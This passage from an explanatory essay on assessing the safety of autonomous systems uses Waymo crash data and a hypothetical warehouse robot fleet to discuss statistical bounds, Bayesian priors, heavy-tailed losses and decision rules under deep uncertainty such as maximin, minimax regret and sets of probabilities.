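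The results were much less certain for smaller groups of crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists, which gave a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer around cyclists or several times more dangerous. Waymo later counted 9 injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected, which clearly suggests the cars were safer, though this count used a different definition of a crash.

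Insurance claims do not depend on what people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for the overall driving population, and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

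The benchmarks have known weaknesses. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so beating it does not make a car "safe". Nearly half of the Waymo crashes they studied happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and they lacked the mileage data by speed limit needed to correct for this. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list post from December 2025, the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises comparisons of low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk driving. Koopman adds that a good average can hide situations in which the risk is high.

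Empty cars also lower the injury figures. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analysed federal reports from all operators and found that, in one comparison, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with a passenger raised the 28% to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. This effect explains less of Waymo's overall result than these figures might suggest, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%.

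Outside researchers depend on operators for much of their data. Waymo supplies its own mileage, though no federal rule requires it to, and operators write the crash narratives. In Jang's analysis, 18% of crashes with a recorded airbag deployment looked too minor to report because the narrative never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by counting every recorded deployment.

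Nobody can yet firmly compare Waymo's fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, while human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. The upper limit on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

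At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles Waymo drove to June 2026. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so up to three of its crashes may have been fatal. The upper limit on its rate would already be below the human rate only if no more than one was fatal. Waymo does not publish that number, and says it has too few miles for a significant result.

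This is much better evidence than anyone had in 2016, but Waymo gathered it by carrying passengers on public roads. Waymo uses it to check its software after release. To decide whether to release each version, it relies on separate tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company running twenty warehouse robots will never collect comparable evidence on its own, and it has to decide whether to use them before they start work.

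### What breaks the bound

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the probability stays the same, and that the trials resemble later use. All three assumptions are less likely to hold for robots that share a learned controller.

Twenty robots do not provide twenty independent tests, because a single fault can affect the whole fleet. If every dangerous fault struck all twenty in the same hour, the 200,000 robot-hours would amount to only 10,000 independent trials, and the limit would rise from 1.5 to 30 serious injuries per 100,000 hours.

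*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models test runs whose results may be correlated. It uses two unknowns: the chance that a run fails, and the chance that it fails given that the previous run did. If the runs are independent, the two are equal. If the second is 90%, failures come in clusters of ten on average, and n runs without a failure give an upper limit on the chance of failure about ten times higher than the 3/n limit for independent runs.

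Software updates also weaken the bound if only the current version's record counts. If the supplier installs a new controller every four weeks, the warehouse's robots log about 6,150 hours on each version. With no serious injuries in those hours, the upper limit for the site is 39 serious injuries a year. That figure is implausibly high, but it correctly reflects how little four weeks of operation can establish. Waymo pools all its software releases to obtain enough miles, which gives a good estimate of the service's effect so far but a weaker one for the next release. Robotaxi recalls show that a fault in one release can matter.

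Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that pooling test results across versions of a learned controller might be reasonable if a simple safety system with no learned parts catches most of the controller's errors. The overall failure rate may then stay roughly constant as the controller changes. They call a constant rate only a first approximation, because a new controller changes which errors the safety system has to catch. For a large update or a move to another country, they instead treat the old and new failure rates as separate but related unknowns.

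New surroundings can change the risk even when the software stays the same. Suppose visitors were on the floor for 1% of the trial, or 2,000 hours. The limit for those hours alone is 150 serious injuries per 100,000 hours. A second site that has visitors 10% of the time could therefore have 15 serious injuries per 100,000 hours from encounters with visitors, ten times the limit for the trial as a whole. Waymo's record has a similar gap because none of its five areas gets much snow.

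Simulation allows many more trials than physical testing. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million miles and simulated more than 10 billion. But simulation tests a system only against the conditions that the simulator reproduces. If a robot's simulator does not model the glare from reflective tape, a billion simulated hours will not reduce the uncertainty about the risk from that glare.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but they cannot reveal crashes that only a robotaxi would cause.

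A company with no recorded injuries might track a more frequent event, such as supervisors taking over from the machine. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in these takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. Takeovers may become less frequent because the machine is improving, or because supervisors have come to trust it.

### Adding what assessors already believe

Bayesian inference can combine the test results with other grounds for confidence the company may have, such as a speed limiter that engineers have thoroughly checked. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible injury rate seemed before the test, and updates it using the results. Most reasonable priors lead to similar answers if the test produced many injuries, but the answer depends heavily on the prior if it produced none. This is a problem for a new kind of robot, because nobody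 can defend a complete prior for it.

Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks assessors only for the beliefs they can defend. It then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the least favourable result. (Another approach, which belongs with the decision rules, keeps the whole set of probabilities.)

Suppose the warehouse's assessors are 80% confident that the robots meet an engineering goal, ε, of one serious injury per million hours. They give no probabilities for any other rate. The company wants to show that the true rate is below p, one per 100,000 hours, and it has n = 200,000 hours without a serious injury.

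The least favourable prior puts all of the 80% exactly on ε, since that is the rate at which good robots are least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 20% just above p, where bad robots are most likely to get through the trial unnoticed. Writing θ for the assessors' 80%, the resulting confidence that the rate is below p is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The good robots would have an 82% chance of a clean trial and the bad ones 13.5%. After a clean trial, the confidence that a robot is good is therefore 0.8 × 0.82 / (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.135), or about 96%.

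| Confidence before the trial that the robots meet the goal | Confidence after 200,000 clean hours that the rate is below one per 100,000 | Clean hours needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 173,000 |
| 50% | 86% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 40% | 571,000 |

The 3/n rule would require 300,000 hours whatever the assessors believed. The two 95% figures mean different things, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that prior confidence can shorten a trial and doubt can lengthen it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that high enough prior confidence could make the mileage required for self-driving cars feasible.

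The result then depends on where the 80% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be sound, then lowering that fraction to allow for doubts about the data. Such records may exist for the warehouse's speed limiter, but there are almost none for the learned controller. An assessor who picks 80% for the controller because it sounds cautious is still guessing, only at an earlier stage.

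The method also prevents one kind of overclaiming. If the company wanted to show a rate below one per ten million hours, which is stricter than the goal, its confidence would stay at zero after any number of clean hours. Nothing the assessors have said rules out a rate between that rate and the goal, so the least favourable prior can put all its probability there.

### Rare accidents and the average loss

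The calculations so far have counted all serious injuries alike. But a single accident can hurt one person or many, and a good estimate of how often accidents happen does not show how severe the worst ones could be. Touzet and colleagues mention heavy tails among the difficulties in modelling the risks of advanced AI. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail when rare but very large losses dominate the average.

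The Pareto distribution is a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. If the smallest loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−a). A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The median is 2^(1/a), and the mean is a/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1. For illustration, an exponent of 1.1 gives a mean of 11 times the smallest loss but a median of only about 1.9 times.

Anyone judging from a typical accident would badly underestimate the average loss. About 93% of losses fall below the mean, while losses more than 100 times the minimum make up only 0.6% of accidents but 63% of the expected total. A company with ten past accidents has a 48% chance that all ten were smaller than the true mean, in which case the average of its records must be too low. A few more years of data will usually add more small losses and make the company more confident in that low estimate.

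No evidence shows that injuries from warehouse robots follow this distribution, and they cannot follow it for accidents of every size because the building holds a limited number of people. If no accident could injure more than 100 people, the mean in the example would fall from 11 to 4.7, even though the cap affects fewer than one accident in 150. A company that cannot estimate the probability of very large accidents may still be able to limit their size by restricting how many people are near the robots or how many robots can start moving at once.

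Minor accidents are also an unreliable guide to severe ones. Waymo's crashes with any injury are down by 82% and its serious ones by 95%, so an analyst who assumed the same reduction for both would have overestimated the number of serious crashes. The same assumption could underestimate severe harm from a robot that rarely bumped into anyone but did so at full speed.

### Which limit to use, and probability per what

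The warehouse fleet's trial produced no injuries, but its injury rate could still lie anywhere from zero to the upper confidence limit. The law does not always settle which end of that range to act on. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act leaves the meaning of "probability" open. An assessor could use an upper confidence limit to deliberately overestimate the risk or a lower one to avoid unnecessary regulation.

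After a trial without harm, the observed rate of harm and its lower limit are both zero, however long the trial lasted. A supplier judged by either figure would do best to test as little as possible. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking", and worry about it because the Act leaves many of the assessments to the companies that provide or use the systems. Judging suppliers by the upper limit would reward testing, because doubling the hours without harm halves that limit.

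Acting on the upper limit can also do harm, because it makes any new machine look dangerous, including one that would be safer than the forklifts it replaces, and delay can itself lead to deaths. Even so, the upper limit seems the better default for serious injuries, because the people exposed to the robots did not choose how short the trial would be. The company should report both limits and check whether the choice between them changes its decision. The choice makes no difference for robotaxi crashes, where even the upper end of the interval from Teoh and colleagues is 60% below the human rate, but it determines the decision for deaths over the same miles, where the range runs from zero to nearly three times the human rate.

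The choice of unit can affect how large a risk seems just as much. Suppose each warehouse robot makes 200 arm movements an hour. The upper limit of 1.5 serious injuries per 100,000 hours is then about one in 13 million movements, which seems negligible. The same limit equals 1.2 serious injuries a year across the twenty robots. At that rate, the site has a 70% chance of at least one serious injury within twelve months, and if 50 people share the risk equally, each has about a 2.4% chance of being seriously injured in a year.

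If one in a million answers from an AI system that gives advice leads to an injury, and the system gives ten million answers a year, about ten people are hurt annually even though any one conversation is very safe. Gasiola and colleagues distinguish the chance that a single interaction causes harm from the chance that at least one does during the year. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

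Comparisons between machines and people also need matching units. Waymo notes that US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator's fleet record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the first figure makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. The warehouse could make a similar mistake by comparing injuries per robot-hour with forklift injuries per operator. For its decision, the most useful figures are probably serious injuries per year on the site and the most exposed worker's yearly chance of serious injury, because dividing the work into more movements doesn't make either figure smaller.

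## Decision rules that work without probabilities

After its trial, the warehouse company knows only that the rate of serious injury is between zero and an upper limit. It still has to choose whether to use the robots on the open floor, in the fenced zone or not at all. A decision rule picks an option from a table of options and possible states of the world. Several such rules need no probabilities, but they can pick different options even from a table as small as this one.

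| Net benefit, £ million | No serious problem | Occasional injuries | Fleet-wide failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 10 | 2 | −40 |
| Fenced zone | 6 | 4 | −6 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These invented figures cover the whole life of the contract and include the cost of injuries. The option of no deployment scores zero because the table measures each option against the present, in which staff lift boxes, drive forklifts and sometimes get hurt. In a fleet-wide failure, the fenced zone loses money mostly because the robots stand idle, though the fault may also injure someone making a repair inside the zone.

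People dispute whether a company should put a price on injuries. If it adds injuries and savings into a single total, £1 million of saved labour cancels out £1 million worth of crushed hands, even though the owners receive the savings and the staff suffer the injuries. The company could list injuries separately from money, but it would still have to decide how much saving justifies how much harm. The rules below take the prices as given.

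These rules also take the table as given. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that anyone who starts from such a table assumes it already lists every option worth considering and every contingency that matters. Describing the states by their effects helps a little, because "fleet-wide failure" covers faults nobody has thought of, as long as they do about the same damage. But a battery fire that spread beyond the fence would fit none of the three columns, so no rule could account for it.

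### Four rules and their answers

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, picks the option whose worst result is best. The worst results here are −40, −6 and 0, so maximin picks the option of not deploying. *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2013) notes that maximin needs less information than any other rule the paper considers, because it requires only a ranking of outcomes. The company could use the rule without saying how much worse −40 is than −6.

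The equal-weights rule treats every state as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average. It goes back to Laplace's idea that people should treat outcomes as equally likely when they have no reason to think one is more likely than another. The averages are −9.33 for the open floor, 1.33 for the fenced zone and 0 for no deployment, so this rule picks the fenced zone.

Minimax regret, from the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each result with the best the company could have achieved in the same state. The shortfall is the regret. The best results in the three states are 10, 4 and 0, which gives these regrets:

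| Regret, £ million | No serious problem | Occasional injuries | Fleet-wide failure | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Fenced zone | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| No deployment | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the fenced zone. Unlike maximin, it counts a missed benefit as a loss, so refusing the robots also carries a potential loss.

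The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between pessimism and optimism in a series of short notes in 1951, whose history *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces. The decision-maker chooses a degree of optimism, α, between 0 and 1, and scores each option as

α × (best result) + (1 − α) × (worst result)

The open floor scores 50α − 40, the fenced zone 12α − 6, and no deployment 0. No deployment is therefore best when α is below 0.5, the fenced zone is best between 0.5 and about 0.89, and the open floor is best above that. At α = 0 the rule is the same as maximin.

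*Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides from TU Delft, recommends maximin to those in charge of health, security or safety, and minimax regret to elected politicians who may have to justify a decision afterwards. A safety manager arguably fits both descriptions, and here the two rules would lead to different choices.

### How each rule can mislead

The main objection to maximin is that it is based only on the worst state, however extreme. If the fenced zone earned £600 million when nothing went wrong and lost £1 in a fleet-wide failure, maximin would still require no deployment. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) starts from this objection. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet special conditions, which are relevant to the precautionary principle.

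The option maximin selects can also depend on the starting point for the comparison. Suppose a manager regards the fenced zone as already settled and measures the other options against it. The fenced zone now scores 0 in every state, the open floor scores 4, −2 and −34, and no deployment scores −6, −4 and 6. The differences between the options are the same as before, but their worst results are now 0, −34 and −6, so maximin selects the fenced zone. If the manager measured everything against the open floor, maximin would select the open floor.

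A defender of maximin can reply that the rule should compare actual outcomes, not gains and losses from a convenient baseline. That seems right. The original table is fair to maximin only because a warehouse without robots does about equally well whichever state the robots would have been in. If the company were replacing equipment whose own dangers were uncertain, giving that equipment a row of zeros would hide those dangers.

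Hurwicz's rule shares this weakness and uses only the best and worst results for each option. Its answers would not change if occasional injuries on the open floor cost £39 million instead of leaving a benefit of £2 million. The rule also doesn't specify how to choose α, so a company that sets α after seeing the table can justify any of the three options.

Minimax regret avoids the baseline problem, because subtracting the same amount from every entry in a column leaves the regrets unchanged. Its weakness is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that the company does not take. Suppose the company could also keep the robots out and pay for a large standby crew, which it would hire out to other warehouses if those warehouses' robots failed. This option is worth −5, −5 and 8 in the three columns.

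The best possible result in a fleet-wide failure is now 8 instead of 0. The largest regret is now 48 for the open floor, 14 for the fenced zone, 10 for no deployment and 15 for the standby crew. The choice changes from the fenced zone to no deployment, even though the fenced zone is no more dangerous than before and the company would not choose the standby crew.

Even the original result depended on the list of options. If the company had ruled out the open floor, the fenced zone and no deployment would have tied, each with a largest regret of 6. Puppe and Schlag show that a new option can change the ranking only if it is better than all the others in at least one state. Adding plainly bad options therefore cannot sway the choice, but a supplier could still sway it by adding an option that looks attractive in one state. The company should repeat the calculation without any option it would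 never accept, and be wary if the answer changes.

Equal weights depend on how the analysts divide up the states, so a different division can change the choice without any new evidence. Suppose they split fleet-wide failure into "bad update" and "shared sensor fault", each with the same results as the original state. The averages over four states are −17 for the open floor, −0.5 for the fenced zone and 0 for no deployment, so no deployment now ranks first. If they instead split "no serious problem" into ten kinds of uneventful year, the open floor would rank first.

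This is a serious problem for hazard analysis because a team that searches harder will list more ways to fail, and under equal weights each new entry makes failure look more likely. A less thorough team would therefore make the robots look safer. The TU Delft slides describe this kind of dependence as unimportant in their field and favour equal weights partly for that reason, but the warehouse has no natural list of states to start from. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, give a similar example from climate change. Someone could assign a 50% chance to warming of at least four degrees within ten years, since it will either happen or not, but the same reasoning would give 50% to at least five degrees.

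### Why no rule avoids every fault

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared the rules by setting out general requirements for a sensible choice and examining which rules satisfy them. The examples above correspond to three such requirements:

- Adding an option should not change how the existing ones rank against each other.
- Adding the same amount to every option's result in one state should not change the choice.
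- Splitting a state into two with identical results should not change the choice.

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule fail the second requirement, minimax regret fails the first, and equal weighting fails the third. Puppe and Schlag add basic requirements, such as that renaming the states should not change the ranking and that an option that is better in every state should rank higher. They show that maximin is then the only rule that satisfies the first and third requirements together with a weak version of the second. Since maximin fails the full version, no rule can satisfy all three requirements and the basic ones.

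Their result assumes that the ranges of possible outcomes in different states overlap. If every outcome in one state is worse than every outcome in another, maximin is no longer the only rule that satisfies the axioms, because a rule that ignored the bad state completely would satisfy them too. The warehouse table comes close to this, with outcomes from −40 to 0 in a fleet-wide failure and from 0 to 10 when there is no serious problem. So the axioms alone may not require the company to consider the disaster, and it has to decide for itself to do so.

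One way out is to stop treating the states alike and give them different weights, which amounts to giving them probabilities. (Info-gap analysis and robust decision making take another route and test how plans perform across a wide range of conditions.)

### Using a range of probabilities

Heal and Millner observe that rules without probabilities are useful when nobody has information about likelihood, but waste that information when somebody has it. The warehouse operator has a little, because it knows that the robots have worked at other sites. It may also be able to estimate the likelihood of occasional injuries from trials, while having almost no evidence about the likelihood of a fault across the fleet.

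Such ranges are common even where data are plentiful. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who enters his details into five online calculators of heart disease risk. The calculators' estimates of his chance of developing the disease within ten years range from 25% to 53%, because their designers chose different data and methods. Heal and Millner plot about twenty published probability distributions for how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The studies use related data and models, so their estimates are not independent and cannot simply be averaged.

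Suppose the warehouse's assessors agree on a probability of 0.2 for occasional injuries, but can only place the probability of fleet-wide failure, p, between 0.01 and 0.2. The probability of no serious problem is then 0.8 − p, and the expected values in millions of pounds are

Open floor: 10(0.8 − p) + 2(0.2) − 40p = 8.4 − 50p

Fenced zone: 6(0.8 − p) + 4(0.2) − 6p = 5.6 − 12p

| Expected value, £ million | p = 0.01 | p = 0.074 | p = 0.2 |
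|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 7.9 | 4.7 | −1.6 |
| Fenced zone | 5.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that someone in this position should calculate each option's expected value under every probability in the set and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values are −1.6, 3.2 and 0, so the company would choose the fenced zone. This rule would be the same as maximin if the set contained every possible probability, including certainty of a fleet-wide failure, and the same as maximizing ordinary expected value if the set contained only one.

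The open floor is best only when p is below about 0.074. Refusing the robots is never best within the range, and this does not depend on the agreed figure of 0.2. As long as p is no higher than 0.2, the fenced zone is worth at least £2 million, whatever the probability of occasional injuries. This is a much stronger argument against refusing the robots than equal weights or minimax regret could give, but it relies on somebody being able to defend 0.2 as an upper limit for p.

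Only the upper limit of the range affects the choice, which would have been the same if the range had run from 0.19 to 0.2. Heal and Millner criticise the rule for giving every probability in the set equal standing and then using only the least favourable one. An assessor who widens the range as a precaution, raising the upper limit above about 0.47, would therefore change the decision to no deployment without any new evidence.

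The result also depends on how highly the company values the injuries. If a fleet-wide failure on the open floor cost £80 million, the open floor would be best only when p was below about 0.036. Halving the original loss to £20 million would raise that threshold to about 0.16, but the company would still choose the fenced zone under the rule, because the range for p extends to 0.2.

Other rules use more of the set. One applies Hurwicz's idea to expected values by taking a weighted average of the highest and the lowest. Under this rule, the warehouse company would choose the open floor only if its degree of optimism were above about two-thirds. Another, the smooth ambiguity model, lets assessors give some probabilities more weight than others. If they thought p = 0.01 four times as plausible as p = 0.2, and ignored values in between, the weighted averages would be £6.0 million for the open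 floor and £5.0 million for the fenced zone. A company that did not mind uncertainty about p would choose the open floor. The model also lets the company give extra weight to the possibility of a low expected value, and with enough extra weight it would choose the fenced zone. This is more flexible, but somebody has to supply the weights, and the company has little basis for choosing them.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a more modest rule, under which one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. The fenced zone beats no deployment throughout the range. The open floor is better than the fenced zone at one end and worse at the other, so the rule does not rank them. The company can still reach a decision if it keeps its present arrangement until another option beats it. It would then move from no robots to the fenced zone and stay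 there until evidence lowered the upper limit of the range. Gilboa and Marinacci think this may describe organisations reasonably well, but report that many people consider such attachment to the status quo less than rational. It is attractive when the risk is physical harm, because people near the robots do not have to accept a new danger on the basis of a disputed number. However, it could also keep a dangerous old process in use when a safer replacement is available.

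### The Bayesian objection

Many economists and statisticians would reject these rules and tell the company to choose a single probability. Their best argument comes from Savage, who in 1954 set out conditions that a person's choices under uncertainty should meet. One is that the person can rank every pair of options consistently. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options give the same result in some state of the world, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet all the conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. The person need not have calculated that distribution or be able to say where it came from.

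Savage invented minimax regret but later lost confidence in such devices. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" ones.

The Bayesian view lets the company check any choice, however it was reached, by working out which probabilities would justify it. On the table's figures, refusing the robots has the highest expected value only if the probability of fleet-wide failure is at least 0.4, so a company that refuses them because of maximin is acting as if it believed the probability was that high. The open floor is best only if the probability is below about 0.105, and that figure assumes no chance of occasional injuries. A manager who finds the implied belief absurd has a reason to reconsider the choice or to admit that the table leaves something out.

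However, a single decision cannot show that a company is incoherent, because a conflict with Savage's conditions appears only across several choices. For example, if occasional injuries have a probability of 0.2, the fenced zone is the best choice for any p between about 0.074 and 0.47, so a Bayesian could have chosen it too.

### Ellsberg's evidence

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) presents a set of choices that reveals the conflict. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV, on the color of one ball drawn from the urn.

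| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No probability can explain both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. The two pairs differ only in the prize for yellow, which is the same for both bets within a pair, so the preferences violate the sure-thing principle.

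Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret do not explain the pattern either because, as Ellsberg notes, they rate the bets within each pair as equal. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which ranks bets by their worst-case expected value, does. The last column of the table gives the lowest chance of winning each bet across all possible mixtures of black and yellow, and people choose the bet with the higher figure in each pair.

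Some of the economists whom Ellsberg questioned, including Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's conditions. Others, including Savage himself, broke them and stood by their choices after thinking again. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the extensive experiments that followed, and Gilboa and Marinacci describe the evidence for the basic pattern as overwhelming. The evidence is less clear for losses, where some studies find that people prefer the unknown odds, so the urn experiments may not reflect how people feel about injuries.

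Ellsberg's explanation is that people respond to the quality of their information as well as to what it implies about likelihood. Ellsberg calls a situation ambiguous when the information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and gives the results of research and development as an example. The behavior of a newly updated controller seems to be ambiguous in this sense. The experiments show that thoughtful people treat known and unknown odds differently, and that a single probability cannot represent this, but not that those people are right to do so. Many economists regard the pattern as a mistake that, like an optical illusion, persists after someone has explained it.

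### The reply to Savage

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that worst-case expected value has a foundation of the same kind as Savage's. In their framework, which is related to his, an option can lead to a lottery with known odds. The standard theory in that framework requires that mixing two options with the same third option never change their ranking, a condition called independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept this condition only where the third option gives the same result in every state.

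Gilboa and Schmeidler argued that choosing between options at random can reduce uncertainty. Suppose a person has to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Either bet has unknown odds, but tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. So a person can be indifferent between the two bets and still prefer the coin toss. Gilboa and Schmeidler added the condition that such mixing never makes a person worse off, and proved that anyone who satisfies their conditions ranks options by the lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities. This answers the objection that the rule is arbitrary, but it doesn't show which probabilities belong in the set, and Savage's theorem is no more help in choosing a single probability.

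Gilboa and Marinacci argue against the Bayesians that Savage's theorem may persuade people that they ought to have a probability, but it does not tell them which one. Good reasons for a particular figure should lead other people to accept it, and without such reasons it is odd to base a weighty decision on it. They write, "Being able to admit ignorance is not a mistake." In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) also argues that a rational person need not be a Bayesian.

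This reply seems strong for a safety manager, who has to answer to the people exposed. Choosing p = 0.05 instead of 0.1 would change the decision. Even Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), two of the strongest critics of ambiguity models, accept part of the point. They acknowledge in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

Heal and Millner conclude that reasonable people can disagree about whether to follow Savage's theory, and doubt that either side will find a decisive argument. They also recall that Savage advised using the theory only in "small worlds", where a person can foresee all the relevant consequences. Unlike an urn, a warehouse whose hazard list is known to be incomplete is probably not a small world. Using a set of probabilities over the same three states does not fix the incomplete list either.

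### Inconsistency over time

The most troublesome objection to using sets of probabilities concerns decisions made in stages. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that the preferences in Ellsberg's experiments look sensible only because each choice stands alone. Their main example also works with the urn of 90 balls.

Suppose a person will win $100 if the ball is yellow. If it is not, someone will say so, and the person must then bet on red or black for the same prize. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, because it wins if the ball is black or yellow. A plan to bet on red could have a chance of winning as low as one-third. In the worst case the plans are worth $67 and $33, so the person plans to bet on black.

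Now the person learns that the ball is not yellow. After updating each probability in the set, the chance of red lies between one-third and 1, and the chance of black lies between 0 and two-thirds. The worst-case values are now $33 for red and nothing for black, so the person switches to red and ends up following the plan they rejected at the start.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein draw out several awkward consequences:

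- If the person paid a small fee for this gamble when a free bet on red or yellow was available, the switch leaves them with the same prizes minus the fee. They are worse off whatever the colour of the ball.
- A person who foresees the switch may pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow. In the warehouse, this would be like cancelling a safety trial for fear of how managers would react to the results.
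- A person who sticks to the plan by force of will can end up reasoning from money already spent. Suppose the $100 prize for yellow costs $30. The person pays, and bets on black after hearing that the ball is not yellow. At $35 the person would not pay, and would bet on red after hearing the same news.

Some economists have tried to remove the reversal by changing how the person updates, so that the person keeps only the probabilities that support the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this makes beliefs depend on the plan, when they should depend on the evidence. In the third example, the person would hold different beliefs about the same urn after the same news, depending on the price of the prize.

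These examples show that a company that applies the worst-case rule afresh at each review may make decisions that conflict with one another. This matters for robots whose software changes every few weeks. The company can reduce the problem by writing down in advance what it will do for each likely trial result, but it then has to keep to that plan even when a new calculation would lead to a different choice. The examples do not show which single probability the company should have used instead. They also do not cover every alternative to Savage's theory, since Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave aside both minimax regret and Bewley's rule.

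Another explanation of Ellsberg's results is that people may carry a habit of suspicion into experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them. The habit is sensible in ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged those odds. On this account, assuming the worst is reasonable only when someone can influence the odds. An attacker looking for dangerous requests that an AI system will answer can influence them, and so, to a lesser extent, can a supplier that chooses which test results to show. With a hazard such as reflective tape, nobody is influencing the odds, so the worst-case rule needs a different defence, such as the fact that the people at risk have not agreed to rely on anyone's guess.

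In the warehouse, the dispute affects the decision only if someone defends a probability of fleet-wide failure below about 0.074. A Bayesian with that belief would choose the open floor. A Bayesian who put the probability between 0.074 and 0.2 would choose the fenced zone, as would a company that used the worst case over the whole range. Whoever argues for a probability below 0.074 should therefore have to provide the evidence. By the rule for trials without failures, establishing 0.074 as an upper limit would require about 40 comparable fleets to each complete a whole contract without a fleet-wide failure. The fleets would not count as independent trials if they all received the same updates.

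## Plans that hold up across many futures and can be changed

The decision rules started from a fixed table of three options, but a company can change an option it doesn't like. It can put a better lock on the fence, run fewer robots, or agree to review its choice in six months. Robust decision making and info-gap theory both make use of this freedom. Analysts take a proposed plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail, without first having to agree on how likely those conditions are.

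### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making as an alternative to what *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls "predict-then-act". In predict-then-act, analysts make their best forecast and recommend the best action for it. This works well when the forecast is accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the decision, or choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong.

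Robust decision making runs the analysis backwards, in four steps:

1. The parties to the decision agree on their goals, their options, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs the model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different set of assumptions, and records how the plan performs.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
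4. The parties compare what each plan costs with the failures it avoids, and either settle on one or return to the first step with a revised plan.

The model has to be roughly right about what would follow from each set of assumptions, but it does not have to predict the future.

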